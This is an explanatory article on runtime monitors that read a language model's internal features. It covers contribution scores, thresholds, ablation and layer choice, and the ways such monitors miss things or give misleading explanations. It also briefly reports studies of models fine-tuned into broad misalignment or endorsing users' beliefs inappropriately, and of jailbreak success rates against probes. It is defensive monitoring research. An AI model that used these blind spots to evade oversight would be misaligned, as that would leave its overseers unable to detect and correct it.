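# Runtime monitoring of internal features in language models: contribution scores, alarm thresholds and audit records

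## How a monitor of internal features works

A runtime feature monitor is a program that runs alongside a language model as it generates text. It reads some of the numbers the model computes while producing each word, and it raises an alarm or writes a record when a score calculated from those numbers crosses a set threshold. More familiar safety filters check the input or output text, often with a second language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) warns that checking every request with a comparably capable second model could double the total cost of serving it. A feature monitor adds only a small calculation because the first model has already computed the numbers it uses.

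Kramár and colleagues helped Google DeepMind put a dense probe into production. A dense probe is a small classifier trained on all the activations at one layer, and it gives a single score with no explanation. A feature monitor first breaks the activations into numbered components, so a person reviewing an alarm can see which components caused it. No company appears to have published an account of a system that logs scores for each component from start to finish. Much of the evidence therefore concerns dense probes, and applying it to feature monitors requires a separate argument.

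### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set out the usual arithmetic. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (a small neural network, short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream:

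r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the residual stream after layer i, a(i) is the attention output and m(i) is the MLP output. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

An activation is the set of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a residual-stream activation has 4,096 numbers. A single position in the residual stream has no particular meaning, so a monitor that watched only one of these numbers would be of little use. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for word embeddings, the vectors with which a model starts. If the embeddings are multiplied by a random invertible matrix and the weights that follow undo the multiplication,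 the coordinates are entirely different but the model produces the same outputs. Much the same is true of the residual stream, because later layers read it through weight matrices.

The neurons inside an MLP block are better candidates, because each passes through a nonlinear function separately, which singles out its coordinate. Many of them still respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An alarm set on that neuron would go off for both Korean text and web requests.

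The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted mixture of many neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network with five concepts and two dimensions. When the concepts were often present, the trained network represented only the two most important. As the concepts became rarer, it represented more of them, using directions that were not perpendicular, because concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

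### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, a monitor needs a list of the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that supplies one. It rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. In the form that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use, with the error written out, the two equations are:

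f = act(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i + ε

- x is the activation, for example 4,096 numbers.
- b_dec is a fixed vector that the encoder subtracts from every activation and the decoder adds back.
- W_enc is the encoder matrix. It has one row per feature, and each row holds as many weights as x has numbers.
- b_enc holds one number per feature, which raises or lowers the match that the feature needs before it becomes active.
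- act is a function that sets most of the results to zero.
- f_i is the strength of feature i on this token, and d_i is that feature's direction in activation space.
- ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the features fail to reproduce.

Training adjusts the weights to make ε small while keeping the number of active features low. Three choices of act matter for monitoring. ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, usually with a separate threshold for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest values across all features and sets the rest to zero.

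Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The largest had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The feature labeled 34M/31164353 is most strongly active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The number after the slash is its index, which identifies it only within that SAE. Another SAE may have no close match for the feature, even if it was trained on the same layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, changing only the random starting values, and found that only 4.81% of the features in one had a close counterpart in the other.

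The evidence that features are better to monitor than neurons is mixed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the Claude work, compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. Newer results make the gap look smaller. Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that could handle subject-verb agreement while every other unit of that kind was held at its average value. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to do this almost perfectly, so the neurons were as compact a description as SAE features. In the Gemma SAEs, 4.39% of the features were close copies of single neurons, but they accounted for 19.2% of feature activity. Of these copies, 83.4% reappeared in the second training run, compared with 1.20% of the other features.

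Neurons are also practical to monitor because they require no SAE, and a neuron's index stays valid until the model's weights change. But Arora and colleagues' agreement test measures only whether a small set of neurons suffices for a grammar task, not whether a reviewer can interpret a neuron's activity.

The reconstruction error is a more serious weakness of features. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large parts of activation space. A feature monitor cannot detect whatever a model represents there. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE, and the model's predictions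 fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. A monitor doesn't change the model's output, because it leaves the activations in place, but it works from the same incomplete description.

### Dense probes and feature monitors

A linear dense probe computes w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is a vector of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. It uses all of x, including the part an SAE would leave in its error term ε. However, its weights are hard to interpret because each applies to a coordinate that has no meaning of its own. A simple feature monitor instead computes Σ w_i f_i + b over the features on its watch list. Each term w_i f_i is the contribution score of feature i, the signed amount that the feature adds to the total.

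Kramár and colleagues credit linear probes to Alain and Bengio in 2016. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, is older. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) cites 1996 work by Olshausen and Field that reconstructed images from a few elements of a large set. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a one-layer language model and listed monitoring a network for a specific feature among the uses of a good decomposition. SAE work from before 2025 is now dated, and TopK and JumpReLU have largely replaced the original training recipe.

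### One token through the monitor

A hypothetical monitor tracks three features of a 65,536-feature SAE. Feature 812 is active on exploit code and has a weight of 1.0, feature 20,417 is active on login credentials and has a weight of 0.5, and feature 51,066 is active on classroom exercises and has a weight of −0.8. The constant b is zero.

1. The model processes a token, and the monitor copies the activation x at the chosen layer.
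2. The monitor calculates the strengths of the three watched features. Suppose they come to 3.0, 4.0 and 1.25.
3. It scores the token: 3.0 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 4.0.
4. It pools the token's score with those of the other tokens in the request. Suppose the request has eight tokens, with scores 0, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0.
5. It compares the pooled score with the threshold, say 2.
6. If the pooled score is higher, it writes an audit record of what it flagged, at what score, and with which versions of the model and the SAE.

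In this example, the pooling rule determines whether there is an alarm. The mean of the eight scores is 1, which is too low to raise an alarm, but the maximum is 4, which is high enough. A third rule, which Kramár and colleagues take from earlier work, computes a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and uses the highest value the average reaches. Here that value is 3, which also raises an alarm. The mean works less well on longer requests, because thousands of ordinary tokens dilute the scores of a few suspicious ones. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues designed one of their own probes around the maximum. Their probes examine only the user's prompt, and a score above the threshold can trigger a protective measure in place of a normal reply. A monitor of the model's output has to repeat the loop for every token the model generates.

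*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) describes a similar loop that uses neurons instead of SAE features. The detector multiplies each selected neuron's signed activation by the neuron's share of the layer's MLP output, then averages the result over the relevant tokens. A logistic classifier turns these averages into a probability. Its training penalises every nonzero weight, so the detector needs to compute only a small set of neurons at run time. The designers chose the threshold on prompts outside the test set and fixed it before testing. The detector pools across tokens before it scores. This order doesn't affect a linear score when the pooling takes a mean, but it does when the pooling takes a maximum.

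### What it costs to watch a few features

With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature's strength depends on the activation and the feature's own row of W_enc, not on other features. Applying one row to a 4,096-number activation takes 4,096 multiplications. Computing fifty watched features takes 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 multiplications per token, while running the full encoder of a 65,536-feature SAE takes 65,536 × 4,096, or about 268 million. Subtracting b_dec adds no computation per token, since an engineer can include its effect in b_enc beforehand.

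An eight-billion-parameter model performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. The full encoder would add about 3% to that, and fifty features less than 0.003%. At two bytes per weight, the full encoder matrix takes up about half a gigabyte of memory and the fifty rows about 400 kilobytes. A linear dense probe needs only 4,096 multiplications. Calculating ε requires every active feature, so a monitor that computes only fifty cannot measure how badly the SAE has fitted the current token.

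The shortcut does not work with TopK encoders, because feature 812 counts as active only if its value is among the k largest, and checking that requires calculating and ranking all 65,536 values. A variant called BatchTopK ranks values across a whole batch of tokens, so one token's features depend on the other tokens in the batch. As *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) explains, users of BatchTopK therefore switch at test time to one fixed threshold, estimated on the training data. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes the same conversion to a JumpReLU encoder. He et al. also convert their ordinary TopK SAEs, and observe that afterwards a feature no longer drops out because others are stronger.

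The conversion seems to have little overall effect. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), the largest change in explained variance was a fall from 0.8577 to 0.8511. But that measure averages over all features, and a single watched feature whose values often lie near the cut-off could change much more. It is therefore safer to set the alarm threshold on the converted encoder, since that is the one that will run.

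### Counting right and wrong alarms

Every error rate must be defined per alarm unit, which is the token, request or whole task in which a false alarm counts once. For example, the unit might be a request, and a monitor might process 10,000 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. More than half of the 179 alarms are still false, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones.

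Both rates depend on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. If three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

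A high AUROC can come from an easy test. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested single SAE features as monitors for which person's name a model was about to produce as the recipient in a sentence. For each feature, the threshold was swept over 50 positive and 200 negative prompts, and all ten features reached an AUROC of 1.00. Reading the output logit directly did equally well, so the features added nothing on this test. The 200 negative prompts are also too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of zero from one of 1 in 1,000, which matters a lot for a service with millions of requests.

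*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a harder test on a similar task, predicting when GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, would get the name wrong. One SAE feature scored 0.839, and the raw residual stream scored 0.929. The paper attributes most of that signal to a quirk of vocabulary in the test sentences and warns that anyone running such a monitor must choose its threshold using the traffic it will monitor.

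## Contribution scores and whether removing a feature confirms them

When a monitor raises an alarm, a reviewer can calculate exactly which features pushed the score over the threshold, as long as the log keeps every term. It is harder to determine whether those features also led the model to produce its output, because that requires an experiment on the model.

### How a score splits into contributions

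Take a linear readout, meaning a score of the form s = w·x + b, as in a linear dense probe. Replacing x with the SAE's breakdown of it, b_dec + Σ f_i d_i + ε, gives

s = Σ f_i (d_i·w) + (b_dec·w + b) + ε·w

The contribution score of feature i is therefore

c_i = f_i (d_i·w)

A feature's contribution to the score is its strength on the token multiplied by the dot product of its direction with the readout w. The dot product is zero when the two vectors are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposing directions, so a very active feature can contribute nothing or lower the score. The rest of the score is a constant, b_dec·w + b, which is the same for every token, plus an error term, ε·w, which varies by token. The sum is exact even with a poor SAE, because ε is defined as whatever the SAE leaves out.

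Suppose a readout depends on three features and the alarm threshold is 1.3.

| Part of the score | Strength f_i | d_i·w | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature B | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Feature C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Constant | | | −0.2 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.5 |

The total of 1.5 raises an alarm, but the features and the constant alone add up to 1.2, which would not. A reader therefore can't account for the alarm from a log that omits the error term.

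Once all the feature contributions are known, subtracting them and the constant from the score gives the reconstruction error's contribution. A monitor that computes only fifty watched features can do the same subtraction, but the remainder also includes the contributions of all the features it skipped. A feature monitor that scores its watch list directly, as Σ w_i f_i + b, has no error term. Its logged contributions and constant always add up to the score, but the score omits anything the SAE failed to capture, so the error leads to missed detections instead.

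Contributions also depend on the baseline, which is zero in the table. If feature A has an average strength of 3.0 on ordinary traffic, only 0.5 of its contribution of 2.0 is unusual, and the other 1.5 could be counted in the constant instead. The total score is 1.5 either way, so a log has to include the baseline used.

### The score, the next word and later behaviour

When the readout is the monitor's own score, contributions explain only the alarm, because the model never uses w. Dropping feature A from the sum would lower the score from 1.5 to −0.5 and cancel the alarm, but the model would still write the same text.

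If the readout is an output token's logit, w is the row of weights the model uses to score that token, and a contribution measures a direct effect on the text. If feature A's direction has a dot product of 0.05 with the row for "delete", the feature adds 4.0 × 0.05 = 0.2 to that token's logit. This calculation holds fixed the normalisation that rescales the residual stream just before the logits, and it leaves out all indirect effects. If feature A comes from a middle layer, its vector stays in the residual stream to the end, but later attention and MLP blocks also take it as input and add outputs that depend on it.

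A safety reviewer usually cares about later behaviour, such as whether an agent runs a command. Many nonlinear steps lie between the feature and that outcome, so no fixed w exists. The analyst has to estimate the effect with gradients or measure it by changing the feature and rerunning the model.

### Contributions to logits in practice

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed published accounting of contributions to logits. They trained their SAEs on the rows of output weights instead of on activations. Each token's row becomes the sum of an average row, a few feature directions d_i multiplied by coefficients, and a residual. This approximates the weights and leaves the activation h exact, the reverse of the situation above. A feature's contribution to the logit difference between two tokens is the difference between its coefficients in the two rows,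 multiplied by h·d_i. The average row cancels, so the features' contributions and the residual's share add up to exactly the logit difference.

On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the small open model Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The features contribute 20.43 logits to this difference and the residual contributes −0.06. The leading features concern software defects. Another prompt describes an untrusted message with an instruction to delete files, followed by a question about how the model should treat that instruction. The model scores "delete" 2.12 logits above "ignore", but the features account for only 0.91 of this, so a reviewer who saw only the features would miss more than half of the difference.

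Across 8,009 logit differences on six models, the features alone gave the right sign 92.6% of the time, with a median relative error of 10.1%. The average absolute error stayed between 0.64 and 0.71 logits regardless of the size of the difference, so it mattered most when the difference was small. He and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if it had the right sign and an error below half the true difference. By that standard, the features succeeded in 23% of the cases with the smallest differences and 97% of those with the largest. Alarms should be affected in the same way, since a modest error term can decide the outcome when a score is just above its threshold.

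The median number of features needed to reach 80% of the summed absolute contributions ranged from 65 to 107, depending on the model. A log that keeps only the top ten will often omit a large part of the score.

A reviewer sees a feature's label rather than its vector, so the labels need checking too. One author checked 99 feature labels from the paper's figures. Of these, 85 were readable, and the other 14 described token forms such as capital letters or leading spaces. Only 66 fitted the topic and had a contribution in the expected direction. For example, a feature whose top tokens are "happy" and "happily" adds a small amount to the logit for "guilty" after a sentence about a jury. That contribution is computed correctly, but the label doesn't explain it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, classified the same features without seeing the author's ratings and agreed with them on 81.8% of the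 labels. The labels come from worked examples, so the share of useful labels among all features could well be different.

Removing features gives better evidence that the contributions reflect real effects on the score. For each logit difference, He and colleagues took the ten features with the largest contributions, removed each one's direction from the activation, and measured how far the score fell. The contributions explained 83% to 93% of the variation in these drops, depending on the model, compared with at most 6% for randomly chosen features. The drops did not always match the contributions in size. The fitted drop was 0.96 times the contribution on Ministral-3-8B but 1.69 times on Qwen3.5-9B.

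A follow-up on two smaller Qwen models traced the excess to overlapping feature directions. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the directions of features A and B each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.2. "Removing" feature A can mean either of two operations. Subtracting A's own share from the activation lowers the score by exactly 2.0. Removing everything along A's direction also removes part of B. Leaving aside the constant and the error, the amount along that direction is 4.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 4.3, so the score falls by 4.3 × 0.5 = 2.15.

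The test changed only the vector that the output weights score, so no later layer could change in response. It supports the contribution calculation but does not show how the model would behave without the feature.

### Estimating effects on behaviour

Ablation measures a feature's contribution directly. The analyst sets the feature to zero or to its average value, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, reruns the remaining layers, and compares the outputs. Each feature requires its own run, so testing every feature is too slow for an SAE with millions of them.

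Gradients offer a shortcut. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, applied it at OpenAI to SAEs that typically have two million features. They start from L, the log-loss on a completion, which rises as the completion becomes less likely. A single backward pass gives g, the gradient of L with respect to the activation a. With ā as the average activation over many prompts, the estimated change in L from resetting feature i to its average is

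δ_i = −(g·d_i)((a − ā)·d_i)

If g·d_i is −0.3, the activation measures 4.0 along the feature's direction, and the average is 1.0, then δ_i = 0.3 × 3.0 = 0.9. Removing the feature's excess activity would therefore make the completion an estimated 0.4 times as likely, since e^−0.9 ≈ 0.41. For a linear readout with a baseline of zero, multiplying a feature's strength by the gradient along its direction gives the same c_i, because the gradient is w everywhere.

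Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned replies to the same prompts and ranked features by the difference in δ between the two. They then steered models with each of the top 100 features, adding or subtracting its direction during generation, and GPT-5 graded the replies. More of these features changed the amount of misalignment than features in the top 100 ranked by difference in activation. The same held for 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs inappropriately. One feature, associated with provocative writing, ranked first in both cases, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also reports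 a causal link between "misaligned persona" features and misaligned behaviour.

Attribution found more influential features than activation did, which is the important result for a monitor. But steering shows only that a feature can produce a behaviour, often at strengths the analyst chose. An alarm concerns one particular reply, which other features may have produced.

### When gradients and ablation disagree

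A gradient measures the slope at the feature's current strength, while ablation sets the strength to zero. The two agree if the slope is roughly constant between those two strengths. Suppose the probability of a behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) and the feature's strength f is 4. The slope there is only about 0.0007, so the gradient method predicts that removing the feature will lower the probability by 0.003. Removing it actually lowers the probability from nearly 1 to 0.5. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn of this failure and mention one remedy, integrated gradients, which average the slope over the path from the baseline to the actual value.

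The gradient shortcut works fairly well at ordinary strengths. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared the two methods on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When zeroing a single feature changed the log-probability of the answer at all, the gradient predicted the direction in 91% to 97% of cases. When they steered by as much as a feature's highest observed strength, the gradient still gave the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the estimate was wrong by more than half its size for most features.

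TopK encoders, which keep only the k strongest features, cause a different disagreement when the readout is a feature at a later layer. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied SAEs on adjacent layers of the small Pythia models. Most of these SAEs keep 16 of 32,768 features active on each token. Zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A feature that enters the top k jumps from zero to near the cut-off value, and one that leaves drops from near that value to zero. The usual gradient method holds the set of active features fixed, so it doesn't capture these jumps.

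Li corrected this by adding the predicted change to every feature's raw score and then choosing the top k again. On one pair of SAEs, the median error in the predicted change fell from 0.739 to 0.121 of the true change. But when Li wrote the corrected feature values back into the model, they predicted its choice between singular and plural verbs less accurately than the uncorrected ones. The features that entered or left the top k implied a larger change in the activation than the model made. Much of the jumping therefore comes from the SAE's selection rule. When one watched feature switches off after another is removed, the model's computation may not have changed as sharply.

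Redundancy can also make ablation results misleading. If two features are each enough to make a model refuse a request, removing either one won't stop the refusal, and a reviewer who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised model, in which copying one component's signal from another input can flip a decision even though removing any single component doesn't. A null result from ablating one feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, and removing related features together is a better test. A linear monitor score doesn't have this problem, because removing a feature subtracts only that feature's contribution from the total.

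### Why a monitor's weights do not show what the model uses

Engineers fit a monitor's weights to activations they recorded and labelled without changing anything in the model. Such data show which features accompany a behaviour but may not show which features produce it. Guo and colleagues give a simple example in which two features always have the same strength, but the output depends only on the second. A probe trained on the first predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising the first by one will raise the output by one, but raising it alone leaves the output unchanged. Recorded activations cannot reveal this because the two features never differ in them.

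Their experiments suggest that the problem is common. They fitted linear probes that predicted the log-probability of the answer from one feature's reading at the final token, then compared each probe's coefficient with the gradient-based effect of changing the feature. For the features that a statistical importance test had selected, the median effect was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the size the coefficient implied. The probes matched the direction of real ablation effects in 17% to 35% of cases. These rates are not directly comparable with guessing, because they counted a prediction of zero as a mismatch and many features were active only on earlier tokens, which the probes did not read.

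In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that the importance test ranked first barely changed the probability. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

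These probes predicted a model's answer from single features, whereas a safety monitor predicts a label such as "harmful", usually from many features or the whole activation. The logical point still applies to monitors because it holds for any statistic computed from recorded activations alone, though the percentages may not carry over. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports similar findings for reasoning, a more abstract behaviour, in its excerpted conclusion. SAEs can favour features that merely occur alongside reasoning, and a small steering study produced minimal changes on benchmarks.

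### Removing the features behind an insider-threat alarm

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examines features that people might actually offer to explain an alarm. The detectors are language models fine-tuned on records of ordinary working days. A day's anomaly score is the model's average loss on the text describing that day, so a day the model predicts badly gets a higher score. The main tests used Qwen3-8B and simulated company logs with scripted incidents. The score comes from the model's predictions and the SAE is used only to explain it afterwards, so this is not a feature monitor.

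The explanation was the five features whose activity on incident days most exceeded their activity on the days of workers who were not insiders. Angdembay set these features to zero and measured the loss on the parts of the text that describe behaviour. On incident days, the loss rose by 4.41 millinats per token (95% interval 1.81 to 7.28). A millinat is a thousandth of a nat, the natural-log unit of loss, so the typical probability of each token fell by about 0.4%. The rise was 4.28 millinats larger than the rise from removing five other features that were often active, so the model did depend on the named features.

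The explanation still failed because the effect of the removal, relative to the control, was 4.60 millinats smaller on incident days than on matched normal days, so the dependence was not specific to incidents. The direction of the effect is also a problem. A higher loss means a higher anomaly score, so features whose removal raises the loss were making the day look less suspicious, even though they were more active on incident days. For one of the five features, a single person accounted for 83% of the activity among the insiders used to select the features.

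These results depend on which control the removal is compared with, so Angdembay built a stricter one. It leaves the named features' readings unchanged, gives the other active features the values they have under the removal, and is no larger than the removal. Among the edits that meet these conditions, it is the one closest to the removal. The effect θ is the change in loss under the removal minus the change under this control. Which edit is closest depends on how the distance metric weights the activation's coordinates. One standard metric weights them equally, and another scales each by its typical size.

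The tipping radius measures how far these weights must move before θ disappears. Let v_k be the rate at which θ changes as the logarithm of weight k increases. Within a distance r, each log-weight can move by up to r/2 in either direction, so the least favourable choice changes θ by about (r/2) Σ|v_k|. Setting this equal to |θ| gives the radius:

r* = 2|θ| / Σ|v_k|

If θ is 3 millinats and the rates sum to 60, then r* is 0.1. Reweighting can then erase the effect without changing the ratio of any two coordinates' weights by more than a factor of e^0.1, about 1.11.

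Angdembay ran this test 34 times on seven language models. In 33 runs, the tipping radius was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard metrics. Rebuilding the controls with those weights and rerunning the models removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Random changes of the same size usually moved the effect by no more than 11%, so an auditor who tried a few random alternatives would have called the effect robust.

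The effects may still be real. Finding the weights that erase an effect requires knowing the outcome, and in the main runs, switching between the two standard metrics changed the effect's size by 1% to 46% but not its sign. Most of the runs used general-purpose models with public SAEs, and in the fine-tuned detectors the effect was often too small to measure. In practice, someone who wants a particular answer can get it with a change that looks harmless. Angdembay recommends choosing the metric before seeing any results and reporting the tipping radius with the effect, which seems the minimum for a company that audits its own monitor.

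### Testing many features without fooling oneself

A reviewer who ablates enough features will, by chance, find some that seem to matter. If 89 features have no effect and each gets a test with a 5% false-positive rate, about four will pass anyway. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual intervention experiments don't solve this problem. Adding prompts until a result looks significant produces even more false positives.

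In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera addresses both problems with a sequential test of whether a feature is causally necessary. The evidence for each feature is an e-value, which works like the winnings from a series of fair bets. In a simple version, the stake starts at 1. For each prompt, the analyst compares the model's output with and without the feature, then multiplies the stake by 1.5 if removal made the correct answer less likely and by 0.5 if it did not. Eight prompts in a row where removal made the correct answer less likely would bring the stake to 25.6. If removal has no systematic effect, both outcomes are equally likely and the stake does not grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the analyst can stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

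Testing many features requires a higher e-value threshold. The e-BH procedure, which Khera uses, limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features it accepts. With K candidates and a limit of α, it accepts the largest group of k features whose e-values all reach K/(αk). For 89 candidates, a limit of 5% and a group of six, each e-value must reach 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. In the betting example, this would take 15 successes in a row.

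Khera tested whether 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small were necessary for working out which person's name completes a sentence. Six features passed, and five of them already had published interpretations that fit the task. A rival method called knockoffs, which tests whether a feature is more informative than a synthetic copy of it, accepted none on the same data. Because knockoffs test for association rather than necessity, the comparison reveals little about which method has more statistical power. The 83 rejected features are not necessarily irrelevant, since some may have effects too small to detect with the available prompts, and others may have backups that take over when they are removed.

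### What a reviewer can say about cause

Angdembay distinguishes three claims about a feature: that it is associated with an incident, that the model depends on it, and that it explains the behaviour, which requires the dependence to be specific to that behaviour and to survive controls. A feature's contribution to a monitor's score accounts exactly for its part in the alarm, but shows only an association with the model's behaviour. Claims about the behaviour therefore need different evidence from claims about the alarm.

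| Claim about feature A | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It added 2.0 to the score, and without it the monitor would not have raised the alarm | A complete list of contributions, with the constant and the error's share |
| It directly raised the chance of this word | Its contribution to that word's logit, relative to competing words |
| Without it, the model would have been less likely to write this reply | An ablation on this request, compared with a control chosen in advance |
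| It shows that the model intended harm | More than a removal experiment can provide |

In the worked example, removing feature A cancels the alarm, but so does removing the reconstruction error, which lowers the score to 1.2. Calling feature A "the cause" of the alarm would hide that the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that no feature accounts for, was just as necessary. It would be better to record that feature A made the largest contribution and that the alarm also depended on the 0.3 contributed by the reconstruction error.

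None of these experiments removed the features that triggered alarms in a live monitor, so the third claim needs new evidence for each alarm. Collecting that evidence is practical for a serious alarm. A reviewer can use one backward pass to rank the active features by their estimated effect on the reply, then ablate the top few. The reviewer should keep the reply's text fixed and measure how its probability changes, because generating a new reply would mix the feature's effect with random variation. Testing five features, each with its own control, takes eleven runs of the request, including one with no edit.

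## Choosing the layers and features to watch

An ablation can test only the features someone has selected, and an alarm can come only from the layers and features the monitor reads. Engineers make both choices before the monitor runs on any traffic, often from a small set of examples. If they choose badly, the monitor misses things without any visible sign of failure.

### What each layer makes readable

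Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the information a monitor can read there changes with depth. After two layers the stream mostly reflects the token itself and its near neighbours, so early layers are best for detecting spelling, word identity and short phrases. By the middle of the model, attention has brought in information from the whole prompt, and a monitor can often read the topic, the tone and what the user wants. The last layers turn this into a prediction of the next token. A late feature may signal that the next word is "password" both when the model is about to leak a password and when it is about to refuse. These are tendencies, and the boundaries differ between models.

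*GAVEL*, a study of rule-based monitoring (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), trained the same detector on four ranges of layers in Mistral-7B, a small open model with 32 layers. Layers 13 to 26 gave the best mix of high detection and few false alarms. Within those layers, the detector caught an average of 95.5% of misuse when it read attention outputs, against 82.3% when it read the hidden units of the MLP blocks. More than half of that gap came from racist content, where the rates were 100% and 31%, so the average is a poor guide to the other eight kinds of misuse.

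Engineers usually choose a layer by running a sweep. They train one monitor per candidate layer on the same examples, set each threshold so that all the monitors flag the same share of harmless requests, and compare detection rates on held-out examples. They then need to test the best layer on new examples, because picking the highest rate favours layers that did well by chance. Suppose that 32 layers all truly detect 80% of attacks and the held-out set contains 100 attacks. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the best of 32 independent measurements would average about 88%. Real layers share test cases and resemble their neighbours, so the exaggeration is smaller, but the best layer's measured rate would still tend to be too high. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared layer ranges on the same nine kinds of misuse as in their main results, so those results may be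 slightly too high.

Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem with random starting values. They trained each probe design from 100 starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. Across designs, this lowered test loss by a median of only 0.003 compared with a typical run, and another run often did much better than the one they picked.

### One middle layer or every layer

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published opposite designs for dense probes, and both companies' work fed into production systems. Kramár and colleagues read one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They don't say why they chose that layer, but they explain that using only one lets them save its activations to disk once and then try many probe designs quickly. At two bytes per number, a layer with 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes per token, or 8 gigabytes for a prompt of a million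 tokens, roughly the length of their longest test prompts. Saving 46 such layers would take about 377 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues list the missing comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations from every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and trained a linear probe on it. They tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against this probe. Probes on fewer layers consistently did worse, by a margin the paper shows only in a chart.

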